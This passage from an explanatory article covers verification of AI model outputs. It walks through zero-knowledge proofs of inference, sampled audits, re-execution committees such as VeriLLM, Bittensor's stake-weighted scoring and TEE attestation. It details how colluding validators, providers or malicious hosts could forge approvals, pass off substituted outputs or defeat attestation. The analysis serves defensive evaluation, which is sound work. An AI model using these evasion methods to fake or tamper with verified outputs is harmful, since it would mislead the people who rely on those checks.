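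The depositor does need to get the key from the right place. If her wallet reads it from the blockchain and only counts signatures, 70 validators can give it the key for a program that always outputs "approve". Solberg also warns that the server must never supply the commitment to the weights or the digest of the lookup tables, since it could choose false tables. With an open model, anyone can recompute both. The depositor must also convert the text into tokens herself, see the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider added, and choose the seed for the model's random choices.

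The 70 can still censor or delay a valid proof, just as they can a challenge, and a provider that works with them can decline to produce one. If the fund's contract treats a request without a proof as refused, the 70 can block any withdrawal without having to prove a false statement.

A proof can be missing even when the prover is honest. On some inputs, an intermediate value in Sable's integer model leaves its permitted range, which makes the model undefined, and the prover has to stop. Since the weights are public, a suspicious client can rerun the model to check whether this happened.

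If the depositor lets the validators check the proof for her, she again has to assume that most of them are honest, as with the wallet that displayed a false green tick.

The size of a proof affects how many people will check it themselves. A Sable proof for one reply is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. That is manageable on a laptop, inconvenient on a phone, and far too much for a smart contract that every node has to run. Solberg describes it as a proof for auditors. A likely remedy is recursion, in which the provider produces a small proof that a verifier would accept the large one, but Solberg has built only the first components of this for Sable.

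### What the proofs cost

Published proving times can cover anything from one matrix multiplication to a complete reply. Many cover one forward pass, in which the model processes all the text so far and scores the possible next tokens. A model generates a 200-token reply one token at a time, so a proof of one pass doesn't establish that the whole reply is genuine.

Before 2026, zkLLM proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof of about 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues), also from before 2026, used a much smaller model, GPT-2. Its proving time was about 25 seconds according to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) and 21.8 seconds according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

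*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) covers a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Wang timed only separate components of his system, ZK-DeepSeek, so it is often a poor guide to what is practical. One matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, more than two days.

| System | Model | What the time covers | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size |
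|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics processor | 803 s | Under 200 kB |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One pass, apparently over 32 tokens | Server CPU | 21.8 s | 101 kB |
| ZK-DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | One matrix multiplication for 24 tokens | Desktop computer | 204,138 s | 32–36 kB |
| NanoZK, measured | Test model of width 128 | One layer | Server CPU | 94 s | 5.7 kB |
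| NanoZK, projected | GPT-2 size, width 768 | One layer | Graphics processor | About 68 s | About 6.9 kB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token window | One H100 graphics processor | About 9 s each, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A complete 16-token reply to a prompt of about 4,080 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |

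These are the developers' own figures, and Xia and colleagues caution that such results aren't directly comparable because the systems use different hardware, security levels and numerical precision. NanoZK's figures for GPT-2 are extrapolations. At 68 seconds per layer, GPT-2's 12 layers would take about 14 minutes in sequence.

Sable and FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, show the clearest progress. Solberg's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model, and about 90 times as long as running the model in a fast commercial format. In 2024, Qureshi had estimated a factor of at least 1,000. The 92.5-second proof cost about 6.4 cents in rented computing time. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time per processor at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server takes to read the prompt.

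The two systems prove different things, though. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most likely next token, not random sampling, and according to Solberg, a provider can cut a reply short and still have it pass as complete. A Sable proof covers every token in the reply, as well as the random choices and the rule for when to stop.

However, FlashProve hides the weights, while each Sable proof reveals some of the encoded weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, so a company that wants to keep its weights secret can't use Sable in its present form.

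Proving whole replies from small models is also possible on ordinary servers. Xia and colleagues list a peak rate of 174 tokens per minute for DeepProve on GPT-2. Proving is much less efficient for short texts. With the same software, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small on only 16 tokens, and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large. The fastest rate claimed for a larger model is 53 tokens per second, for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, but Xia and colleagues note that this figure comes from a blog post by the vendor, Attestable, and has not been peer reviewed.

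Gong and colleagues point out that a provider can send a reply at once and produce the proof later if someone selects that reply for an audit. This suits a chatbot, where users can complain afterwards. The fund's contract has to wait for the proof before it pays, because it can't reliably recover the money afterwards.

### Checking only a sample

The sampling method of Anchuri and colleagues avoids most of this overhead. The provider commits to all the activations from a run in a Merkle tree, then opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. Its proofs are moderately larger than those of full proof systems, but full proof systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for billion-parameter models.

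Because the soundness guarantee is weaker, Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for audits and for providers that face penalties. Repeated queries give the client more chances to detect cheating. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a provider that has switched models, the client would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it within 100 queries. The method works well for monitoring a subscription service, but it offers little protection to the fund, where one false approval could empty the account.

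Song's FlashProve-Next uses sampling for a different reason, to check the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran. The provider therefore doesn't have to serve an integer version. FlashProve-Next tests random blocks of the computation and random tokens, and accepts small rounding differences. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k samples miss all of it with probability (1 − σ)^k.

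The default settings guarantee detection only when at least half the computation, or half the generated tokens, is wrong. A provider could replace 49 per cent of the tokens in every reply and stay below that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Even then, if the fund's model wrote a page of reasoning and ended with "refuse", a provider could change that last word and have a good chance of escaping detection. Song explicitly excludes small changes of this kind from the guarantee.

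### When the proof system itself fails

Soundness is a property of a mathematical protocol under certain assumptions. The assumptions can be wrong, and programmers can implement the protocol incorrectly.

In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, which describes an attack on the Fiat-Shamir transform. Researchers had already shown that the transform was unsafe for some protocols they had designed to fail. The new attack worked on a standard protocol based on GKR, a method that chains sumchecks through the layers of a computation.

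The attackers construct a program that computes the protocol's hash as part of its work. The program can therefore predict the supposedly random number that the verifier will use, and produce an error that disappears at that point, much as ((19, 22), (48, 48)) passed the matrix test when r was (2, 5). The attackers also show how to rewrite any program so that it allows a valid proof of whatever output the attacker wants. The rewritten program behaves exactly as before, so testing its behaviour wouldn't reveal the change.

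Researchers carried out this attack as a demonstration, not a theft. Developers can defend against it by rejecting programs that can compute the hash, or by choosing a hash too complex for the permitted programs to compute. These measures block the known attack but don't prove that the transform is safe in general.

Xia and colleagues place most provers for large models in the same broad family of proof systems, so the attack is relevant to AI, although it doesn't automatically break every such prover. A provider can hide a hash computation much more easily in an architecture it supplies itself than in a published transformer architecture it has to use, which leaves little room for one. This is another reason for someone independent to examine the program behind the verification key.

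Developers can also apply the transform incorrectly. If they leave C out of the data that determines r, a prover can compute r first and then pick a false C to match. In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed mistakes of this type, which it named Frozen Heart, in several open-source proof libraries. The usual fix is to include the missing values in the hash.

Developers can also make the more mundane mistake of leaving out a constraint. The proof covers only the equations they wrote down, so if one is missing, a prover can freely choose the value it should have fixed. In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, a private payment service on Ethereum, found that their equations didn't force the output of a hash calculation to be correct. Anyone could have forged a deposit and withdrawn other people's money. The developers used the flaw to move the funds to safety, then deployed a corrected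 version.

Such a mistake can be made in many places in a language model. Solberg had to add two range checks per layer to keep values from wrapping around the prime. Formal verification can help, but it may not cover the code that people run. Solberg says Anthropic's researchers verified FlashProve's protocol using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but only tested the software that implements it.

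Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, a procedure that uses secret random numbers to generate public parameters. Anyone who keeps the secrets can forge proofs. Projects usually divide the setup among many participants so that the parameters are safe if at least one of them destroys their share of the secrets.

The setup procedure can be flawed even if every participant is honest. In 2018, the cryptographer Ariel Gabizon discovered that the setup for Zcash, a private digital currency, had published values that should have stayed secret and could be used to create counterfeit coins. Zcash's developers replaced the proof system later that year and found no evidence of counterfeiting, but the currency's privacy made it hard to be certain.

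A faulty setup has also led to losses. In early 2026, attackers reportedly took tokens worth about $2.3 million from FoomCash, a cryptocurrency lottery, though the project later recovered part of them. The developers had skipped a setup step, which left two parameters equal when they should have been independent. Attackers could therefore cancel out the part of the check that depended on the statement being proved, so a proof of almost anything would pass. Sable and NanoZK avoid this risk because they don't use a trusted setup.

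The depositor who checks every proof herself is no safer from these failures than one who trusts the validators. All 100 validators could be honest and still accept the forgery, because it passes the check they all run. A second verifier from an independent team may catch a coding error in the first, but it won't catch a missing constraint or bad parameters if both verifiers use the same key. Somebody has to run the model again and compare the answers to detect those.

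## Networks that vote on outputs: VeriLLM and Bittensor

Re-execution committees run the model again, so they don't need a proof and can catch errors that a flawed proof system would miss. But anyone who relies on the result has to trust the committee's vote.

VeriLLM, a protocol from the company Gradient Network and several university researchers, makes the second run much faster than the first. Bittensor, a large network with its own currency, has validators score the quality of answers instead of checking how a model computed them. Both depend on honest validators holding most of the voting weight.

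### How VeriLLM checks an answer

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) relies on a language model being able to read text much faster than it can write it. Writing a reply requires going through all the model's weights for every token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Once the reply exists, a checker can feed the prompt and reply through the model in one parallel pass. This produces the activations for every token, which should match the provider's apart from rounding.

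The protocol works as follows:

1. A central service called the scheduler picks one node to produce the answer and several others to form the committee. It uses a verifiable random function, which turns the request and the scheduler's secret key into a random-looking number, with a proof that the scheduler calculated it correctly.
2. When the answer is complete, each committee member runs the single pass and posts a Merkle root of its activations for the last token.
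3. The scheduler sends the provider's activations to the members. Each member compares them with its own for every token and posts a hash that commits it to a verdict.
4. The scheduler draws random positions in the last token's activations. The members reveal their verdicts and their numbers at those positions.
5. A smart contract checks the numbers against the Merkle roots, compares them with each other and with the provider's, and counts the verdicts. Members who agree with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose stake.

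Committing before revealing stops a lazy member from copying the others' work, so a member that never ran the model would have to guess the model's activations. But it doesn't stop members who have agreed on their numbers in advance.

The comparisons need a tolerance because different processors round differently. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia RTX 5090 and compared 3,584 activations. The exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size, differed in about 3 per cent of them. That rose to about 17 per cent when the Nvidia processor ran a compressed version of the model. When comparing all tokens, VeriLLM accepts a run only if fewer than 5 per cent of the exponents differ and the numbers meet three other conditions.

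With these thresholds, the test caught 99.85 per cent of the simulated cheating and wrongly rejected 1.9 per cent of honest runs. The simulations covered shortcuts such as using a compressed model or skipping the check. They are weaker evidence of how the test would perform against an attacker who knows the thresholds and designs changes to stay within them.

The contract can't run the model, so it can only check whether the numbers agree. If the provider and most of the committee use the same invented activations, the contract accepts the answer as correct and penalizes the honest members for disagreeing.

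### Does checking cost 1 per cent?

Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1 per cent as long as inference. Checking a reply in a single pass involves about as many multiplications as generating it, but it is faster because the processor goes through the weights once for the whole text instead of once for each new token.

The size of the saving therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the reply. Suppose the prompt has n tokens and the reply has m. A processor takes time p per token when it reads many together and time d per token when it writes them one by one. Then:

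checking time / inference time = (n + m)p / (np + md)

If writing a token takes 100 times as long as reading one, checking a long reply to a short prompt takes close to 1 per cent of the time needed to run the model. The figure is 4.8 per cent for a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply. The fund's model might read 4,000 tokens of account records and answer with the single token "approve". Checking that answer would take about 98 per cent of the time needed to run the model, so the fund would save almost no time by checking instead of rerunning it.

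The paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues ran a test with 512 prompt tokens and 128 output tokens, for which their formula gives a ratio of 80 per cent. They report 0.78 per cent in the text and 2.4 per cent in a table. The 0.78 per cent figure equals 1/128, which would be correct if reading all 640 tokens took only as long as writing one. Checking long replies probably takes little compute, but 1 per cent isn't a safe general estimate. If five committee members each run the pass, they use five times as much compute in total.

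The blockchain fees add little to the cost. Wang and colleagues measured fees totaling about a third of a cent per task on Optimism, a low-cost network built on Ethereum.

### From one honest member to an honest majority

The first version of the paper claimed that VeriLLM was secure if each committee had at least one honest member online. That member could overrule the others by submitting a zero-knowledge proof that the answer was wrong, much as one honest challenger can in the dispute systems described earlier.

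The current version replaces the proof with a second, larger committee. Its security argument requires an honest majority among all the nodes from which the scheduler draws committees. If r is the probability that a node is honest and μ is the small probability that an honest run falls outside the tolerance, the condition is:

r > 1 / (2(1 − μ)²)

If μ were 1.9 per cent, r would have to be above 52 per cent. An appendix to the current version still says that one honest verifier per task is enough, but the calculations no longer support this.

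The change gives up a valuable protection. If 70 out of 100 validators were dishonest, a single honest one could still win by presenting a valid proof, but its vote alone would lose. However, the original design was hard to implement because proofs for large models required an extremely large amount of computation in 2025.

Proofs have since come to require less computation, but they wouldn't fit easily into VeriLLM. Solberg's proofs, for example, cover an integer version of the model, so they couldn't settle a dispute about the floating-point version that VeriLLM's providers run.

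### The odds of drawing a corrupt committee

Even an honest population can produce a corrupt committee by chance. Suppose a fraction q of the population is corrupt and the scheduler draws m members independently, with m odd. The chance of a corrupt majority is:

Σ C(m, i) · q^i · (1 − q)^(m−i), for all i above m/2

C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of m. With five members and 30 per cent of the population corrupt, the chances of drawing exactly three, four or five corrupt members are 13.2, 2.8 and 0.2 per cent. The adversary therefore has a majority about 16 per cent of the time.

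| Corrupt share of the population | Chance of a corrupt majority among 5 members | Among 101 members |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.0013% |
| 45% | 41% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.999% |

The larger a randomly drawn committee is, the more closely it tends to resemble the validator population. A larger committee therefore helps when 30 per cent of validators are corrupt, but makes things worse when 60 per cent are, because a small committee will sometimes have an honest majority by chance.

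If one honest committee member can prevail, larger committees help no matter what share of nodes is corrupt, as long as some nodes are honest.

To get a false approval through VeriLLM, the adversary must control both a majority of the committee and the node that produces the answer. With 30 per cent of the population corrupt and a committee of five, the chance of this is about 0.163 × 0.3, or 5 per cent.

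However, VeriLLM can also split a large model into slices, each with its own provider and committee. Each committee checks its slice using the activations it receives from the slice before, so capturing one slice can be enough. The captured slice could pass on activations from a different request that deserved approval, and the honest slices after it would correctly turn them into "approve". With four slices, the chance of capturing at least one is about 18 per cent for a single request and about 87 per cent over ten separate requests. The fund could limit how often someone may resubmit a request, or use committees much larger than five.

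The scheduler also has some influence over the draw. The verifiable random function stops it from choosing members freely, and Wang and colleagues found that removing this randomness made collusion 6.4 times as successful. But the function always gives the same result for the same request, and the scheduler can calculate it in advance. If the scheduler is working with the requester, they can keep changing the wording slightly until the draw gives them a corrupt committee. With five members and 30 per cent of the population corrupt, this would take about six attempts on average. Using a random number that nobody knew until after the request was final would prevent this.

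### Appeals when the majority is hostile

An appeal to a second committee is useful when the first was an unlucky draw from a mostly honest population. Wang and colleagues calculate how large the second committee has to be for its chance of error to stay below ξ:

m′ > ln(1/ξ) / (2(r(1 − μ) − ½)²)

For a 1 per cent chance of error and a negligible μ, the second committee needs 58 members if 70 per cent of the population is honest, and 231 if 60 per cent is. If only 51 per cent is honest, the committee needs about 23,000 members, which may be more than the network has.

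The formula also gives a committee size of 231 if only 40 per cent of the population is honest, because it squares the honest share's distance from one half. The guarantee doesn't apply in that case, and a committee of that size would side with the adversary at least 99 per cent of the time.

It also isn't clear who can appeal. One passage lets the provider or any committee member dispute a result, but the penalty rules cover only appeals by a provider whose answer the committee rejected. If nobody else can appeal, a false approval stands as soon as a corrupt committee accepts it. If honest members can also appeal, their appeal goes to another committee drawn from the same population.

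The penalties are meant to encourage only honest providers to appeal. In the paper's example, a provider gains 6 units if the committee accepts its answer and loses 2 if the committee rejects it. It can then appeal. If it wins, it ends up with a gain of 6, and if it loses, with a total loss of 10. With a probability p of winning, an appeal is worthwhile when:

6p − 10(1 − p) > −2, which means p > ½

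If most nodes are honest, an appeal is likely to succeed only when the provider's answer is correct, as the rule intends. If 60 per cent are corrupt and the second committee has 101 members, the incentives reverse. An honest provider has about a 2 per cent chance of winning an appeal and would lose 9.7 units on average, so it does better to accept the loss of 2 units. A dishonest provider that an honest committee happened to reject can expect to gain 5.7 units by appealing.

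The penalties also hurt honest committee members. Each member on the winning side gains 6 units and each member on the losing side loses 2. If 60 per cent of the population is corrupt, honest members of large committees almost always lose, so their stake gradually shrinks while the attackers' stake grows. If the scheduler draws members in proportion to stake, as the paper allows, each round makes the attackers more likely to control the next committee.

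Wang and colleagues report detecting more than 99.8 per cent of each kind of attack they injected, usually within three seconds. These results suggest that honest members can recognise a false answer, but don't show that they can get it rejected when they are outnumbered.

### How Bittensor's validators agree on a score

Bittensor consists of many markets called subnets, each for a particular service such as text generation or data storage. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes Bittensor as the largest decentralized AI project, with a market value of about $2.1 billion in April 2025. At that time, the network gave 41 per cent of each subnet's new coins to miners, 41 per cent to validators and the people who lend them stake, and 18 per cent to the subnet's creator.

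Scores are validators' opinions about the quality of an answer, so a high score doesn't mean that a particular model produced it. A validator might prefer one translation to another without knowing which weights the miner used. A proof of inference could establish which model a miner had run, but it couldn't replace the scores.

Bittensor combines the scores with an algorithm called Yuma Consensus. As Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a guide updated in August 2026, explains, validators submit a weight for each miner, and the algorithm calculates the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. It reduces any higher weight to that level, which is called clipping. If S_i is validator i's share of the stake and W_ij is its weight for miner j, the maximum for miner j is the largest w for which:

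Σ S_i ≥ 0.5, summed over the validators with W_ij ≥ w

This is a median weighted by each validator's stake. It prevents a minority from awarding itself excessive scores, but a majority can set any score.

Suppose a subnet has two miners. One does good work, and the other, which belongs to an attacker, does almost none. Honest validators hold 40 per cent of the stake, and a coalition working for the attacker holds 60 per cent.

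| | Good miner | Attacker's miner |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from honest validators (40% of stake) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight from the coalition (60% of stake) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Maximum after applying the median | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stake-weighted total after clipping | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Share of the miners' rewards | 15% | 85% |

Only 40 per cent of the stake supports a weight of 0.9 for the good miner, so the algorithm clips that weight to 0.1. The attacker's miner keeps its weight of 0.9 because 60 per cent of the stake supports it. If the honest validators held 60 per cent instead, the rewards would be reversed, because the algorithm follows the majority of stake whichever side is honest.

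The coalition also receives most of the validators' rewards, because Bittensor pays validators more for supporting miners that score well and penalises weights above the accepted maximum. Under the default penalty, the honest validators in the example would eventually receive about 12 per cent of the validators' rewards, despite holding 40 per cent of the stake, so their share of the votes will fall unless they buy more stake.

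An attacker may not need a majority at the start. A more technical Bittensor page, also titled *Yuma Consensus*, reports simulations of networks with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. When honest validators' scores varied widely, an attacker who held 40 per cent of the stake and whose miners did 30 per cent of the useful work could gain a majority over time. Wide variation makes inflated scores harder to distinguish from honest disagreement.

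Luus, Steeves and colleagues found a similar attack in an earlier paper, *Stake-Based Consensus for Utility Scoring*, with 40 per cent of the stake and 25 per cent of the useful work. Their design used a stake-weighted average instead of the median, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Requiring more than half the stake to agree doesn't solve the problem. Bittensor found that with a threshold of 60 per cent, the honest side had no protection if it held less than 60 per cent of the stake, even if its miners did all the useful work. With a threshold of 40 per cent, smaller coalitions could manipulate the rewards. It therefore recommends 50 per cent, and its simulations assume that the honest side holds a majority of the stake at the start.

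### Who holds Bittensor's stake?

To study how much stake an attacker would need in practice, Lui and Sun collected daily records from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, covering all 64 subnets and 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held about 90 per cent of the stake. They held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, under 1 per cent of the wallets together held enough stake for a majority.

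These figures suggest that a small group could have controlled the scores in many subnets, though they don't show that any group did. Lui and Sun also discuss attacks that reorder or reverse transactions, but controlling a subnet's scores wouldn't let a group do this. Bittensor explains that Yuma Consensus governs scoring within subnets, while a separate process validates the blockchain.

The percentages also overstate how concentrated the stake was among validators, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote on scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1 per cent held 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet, which is still very high but considerably less than 90 per cent.

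Lui and Sun also measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is less sensitive to the number of nearly empty wallets. The index is the sum of the squares of all holders' shares, so it equals 1/n if n holders have equal shares. Its median was 0.089 for all wallets and 0.06 for validators, equivalent to about 11 and 17 equal holders. Nine of those 17 would be enough for a majority. Older subnets and those with more participants tended to be less concentrated.

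Counting wallets rather than people can bias the results in either direction. If one person owns several wallets, control is even more concentrated than it seems. But a validator may also vote with stake lent by many people, who could withdraw it if the validator misbehaved. Lui and Sun left lending to future research. Both work for FLock.io, which also develops decentralized AI and so may have an interest in the comparison, although the underlying records are public.

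Lui and Sun propose capping the voting weight of any wallet at the 88th percentile of stakes. In their simulations, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 per cent in the median subnet. They also tested formulas under which voting weight grows more slowly than stake, but these only doubled or tripled the share needed.

A large holder could get around both remedies by splitting its stake among many wallets. For example, if voting weight were the square root of stake, 10,000 coins in one wallet would have a weight of 100, but the same coins split evenly among 100 wallets would have a combined weight of 1,000. The cap would work only if opening more validator wallets was expensive or the network could detect that they belonged to the same holder.

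Bittensor introduced a major redesign the day after Lui and Sun's data end, so their figures describe the old network. In that network, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new coins among the subnets. Under the new system, the division depends on how much people stake in each subnet. Lui and Sun expected this change to substantially affect concentration.

Later measurements are less thorough. According to the anonymous blog TAO Outsider, the ten largest validators have held about 34 per cent of all stake since the redesign. This suggests that ten validators couldn't outvote the whole network, but a much smaller group might still control an individual subnet. TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* reports that the trading site Taoswap now displays the minimum number of holders who could control each subnet. This number is more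 useful for assessing an attack than a percentage of wallets, though several of the holders counted could still be the same person.

### Splitting control among validators

A network can also use groups of nodes to control access to an AI system. Ben Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* proposes a way to stop people from copying part of a powerful decentralized AI and giving it harmful goals. Goertzel leads SingularityNET, a project trying to build one.

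In his design, the most valuable part of the AI is a controller that selects the next reasoning step. The network would divide the controller into secret shares and distribute them among many nodes. The nodes would use secure multiparty computation, which lets them calculate a result together without revealing their shares to each other. They would reveal only the next step. Someone who broke into a single node couldn't steal the controller, because no node would have all of it.

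A common form of secret sharing hides a number as the value of a straight line at x = 0. If the secret is 42, the line might be y = 42 + 5x. Each node receives one point on the line as its share. The first gets 47 (at x = 1), the second 52 (at x = 2), and the third 57 (at x = 3). Any two nodes can work out the line, and so the secret, from their shares. A single node can't, because for every possible secret, some line passes through its point. Real systems do this in a finite field and use more complex curves to require more than two shares.

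If the fund's 100 validators used this method with a threshold of 67 shares, the 70 dishonest ones could combine theirs and reconstruct the whole secret. With a threshold of 71, they couldn't, but the 30 honest validators would be unable to use the system without them. In general, if k of n nodes are corrupt and it takes t shares to use the secret, the network needs:

t > k to keep the secret, and t ≤ n − k so that the honest nodes can use it by themselves

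Both conditions can hold only if k is less than n/2. Secret sharing therefore also needs an honest majority to keep the controller both safe and available.

Goertzel would set different requirements for different tasks. A dangerous request might need approval from reputable nodes in several fields, as well as independent validators and a governance group. This would help if attackers controlled many nodes of one kind and few of the others. But Goertzel acknowledges that an adversary could corrupt an authorised group or create enough false identities to form one. Even an authorised group could use the system to do harm. An attacker might also train an imitation of the controller by observing its decisions over a long period, without stealing any shares.

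The proposal is at an early stage, and Goertzel is still working out the mathematics. If it works as intended, it will make the system much harder for an outsider or a small group of insiders to copy. It would not stop an authorised coalition that turns hostile from reconstructing the controller in private and running it without the network's limits and monitoring. If the network later expelled those nodes and gave new shares to the rest, the attackers would still have their copy.

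## Hardware attestation when the operator controls the machine

Committee votes and secret sharing both fail when too many node operators are dishonest. With hardware attestation, the processor signs a statement about which code it is running, using a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to have. An operator who approves a result without running the model then can't produce the right signature.

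The signed statement is about a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's other software can't read or change. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor blocks outside access to this area's memory and, in many designs, also encrypts it. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Cloud companies run many virtual machines on one server, under a program called a hypervisor.

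When a TEE starts, the processor hashes the code it loads to produce a measurement. It signs the measurement with a key derived from a secret inside the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates link that key to the manufacturer's root key. Anyone who checks the signature and certificates can confirm that a genuine chip loaded code with a particular hash. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that this doesn't show whether the code is correct. The attestation is still valid if a bug in the code turns "refuse" into "approve".

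### From request to signed answer

Most of a language model's computation runs on graphics processors, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia introduced protection for graphics processors with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Cocoon's *GPU Confidential Computing*, the documentation for one attested AI service, explains that each of these processors has its own attestation key, burned into the chip.

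Suppose a depositor sends a withdrawal request to the fund's model. A typical exchange would work like this:

1. Her device sends a random number, as in the procedure that Prem, a seller of attested inference, documents for its own service.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. The main processor signs a report containing the measurement, the machine's security settings, the random number and a hash of the public key.
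3. The graphics processor signs a second report, which shows that it is genuine and in its protected mode.
4. Her device checks both signatures against the manufacturers' root keys and compares the measurement with the one it expects. It also looks for the random number, which an old report wouldn't contain.
5. She encrypts her request so that only the program can read it. The program hashes the weight file, compares the result with the commitment, and runs the model on the graphics processor.
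6. The program signs the input, the output and the commitment with its private key, and her device checks the signature.

The program has to hash the weights because the measurement normally covers only what the processor loads at the start. Otherwise, the operator could substitute a cheaper model without changing the measurement. The depositor also needs to know which measurement to expect, ideally from someone independent who has inspected the source code and compiled it.

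Attestation is much faster than a proof of inference. In Sakurai's tests, ordinary verification of a TDX report took about 14 milliseconds, compared with 19 seconds for one of Solberg's proofs. A phone wallet could easily do this itself instead of relying on validators. The model also runs at nearly full speed, and the operator can't read the prompt or the weights as long as the hardware's protection holds.

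### What a malicious host can still do

The designers of these systems assume that the operating system and hypervisor outside the TEE are hostile. SEV-SNP, for example, records the owner of each memory page in a table so that the hypervisor can't secretly swap one page for another. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the user has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, but not employees with full control of the hypervisor. The cloud company that runs the hypervisor usually also houses the machine, so a user who distrusts the company's hypervisor still trusts the company not to tamper with the running hardware.

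Even with intact hardware, the host decides when the virtual machine runs. The host can pause the machine indefinitely, or run it one instruction at a time and watch for side effects. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier attacks in which the host injected interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and run other code) to corrupt a protected virtual machine. A host may also be able to trace which parts of memory the machine uses. AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on such tracing in Intel's system, describes these techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model.

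All network traffic also passes through the host. Encryption stops the host from reading or changing messages, but the host can still drop or delay them, so 70 dishonest operators can withhold a genuine approval just as they can censor a proof.

A subtler attack is to give the program old data. Suppose the fund's program allows $10,000 of withdrawals a day and saves the running total to an encrypted disk. The host could restore a copy from that morning, when the total was zero. The copy would decrypt correctly, and the program would allow another $10,000. To prevent this, the program could record the total on a blockchain the operator doesn't control. Processors can have a similar weakness. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* reports that a malicious hypervisor could make the security processor on two recent generations of server chips read stale data, losing the virtual machine's latest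 changes.

The host's operating system can also give false answers when a program requests memory, files or the time through system calls. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that false answers alone could let a hostile operating system take control of a program whose memory it couldn't read. For example, a program that asks for unused memory might receive the address of memory it is already using, and then overwrite its own data.

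An SGX program has to check every answer it gets from the operating system. TDX and SEV-SNP reduce this problem by putting the operating system inside the protected virtual machine, but the operating system still relies on the host for some information. Shen and Qin cite work by Takekoshi and colleagues, who injected code into a protected operating system through tables that describe the machine's hardware. The initial measurement doesn't cover those tables, so it would still match after the attack.

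### Software attacks on AMD's attestation

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows that a hypervisor can read protected memory and forge attestation reports on AMD processors by misdirecting traffic between parts of the chip. SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, is meant to prevent both. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time and didn't require physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traces the flaw to a missing check in the firmware of some Zen 5 products and lists updates that fix it. *BreakFAST* (2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP through the same internal connections.

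Attestation reports include the firmware version, so a depositor can reject machines that haven't installed the fixes. This works only if an operator can't forge the version number. AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, derived from a secret root seed s in the chip. In simplified form, the value for version v is:

s_v = H^(255−v)(s)

H^(255−v) means applying a hash function 255 − v times, so version 10 takes 245 hashes and version 9 takes 246. Someone who has the value for version 10 can hash it once more to get the value for version 9, but nobody can reverse the hash to go from 9 to 10. Breaking into old firmware therefore shouldn't give an attacker the key for a newer version.

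Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, a processor in AMD's Milan generation, using software alone. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the keys for every firmware version and forge a report that appears to come from fully updated firmware. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an earlier one, MilanLaunchy, which exploits previously disclosed flaws. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that AMD fixed the problem in 2021 and that the attack doesn't work on later firmware.

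This is only partly reassuring. Shen and Qin assume that the operator can reinstall old firmware, which is realistic for anyone who owns the server. A cautious depositor should therefore reject attestations from Milan processors, regardless of the reported firmware version, unless she trusts the operator.

### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. Sakurai identifies deterministic memory encryption as a major root cause of two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. With such encryption, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value until the key changes. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values, which may be enough to work out a secret key.

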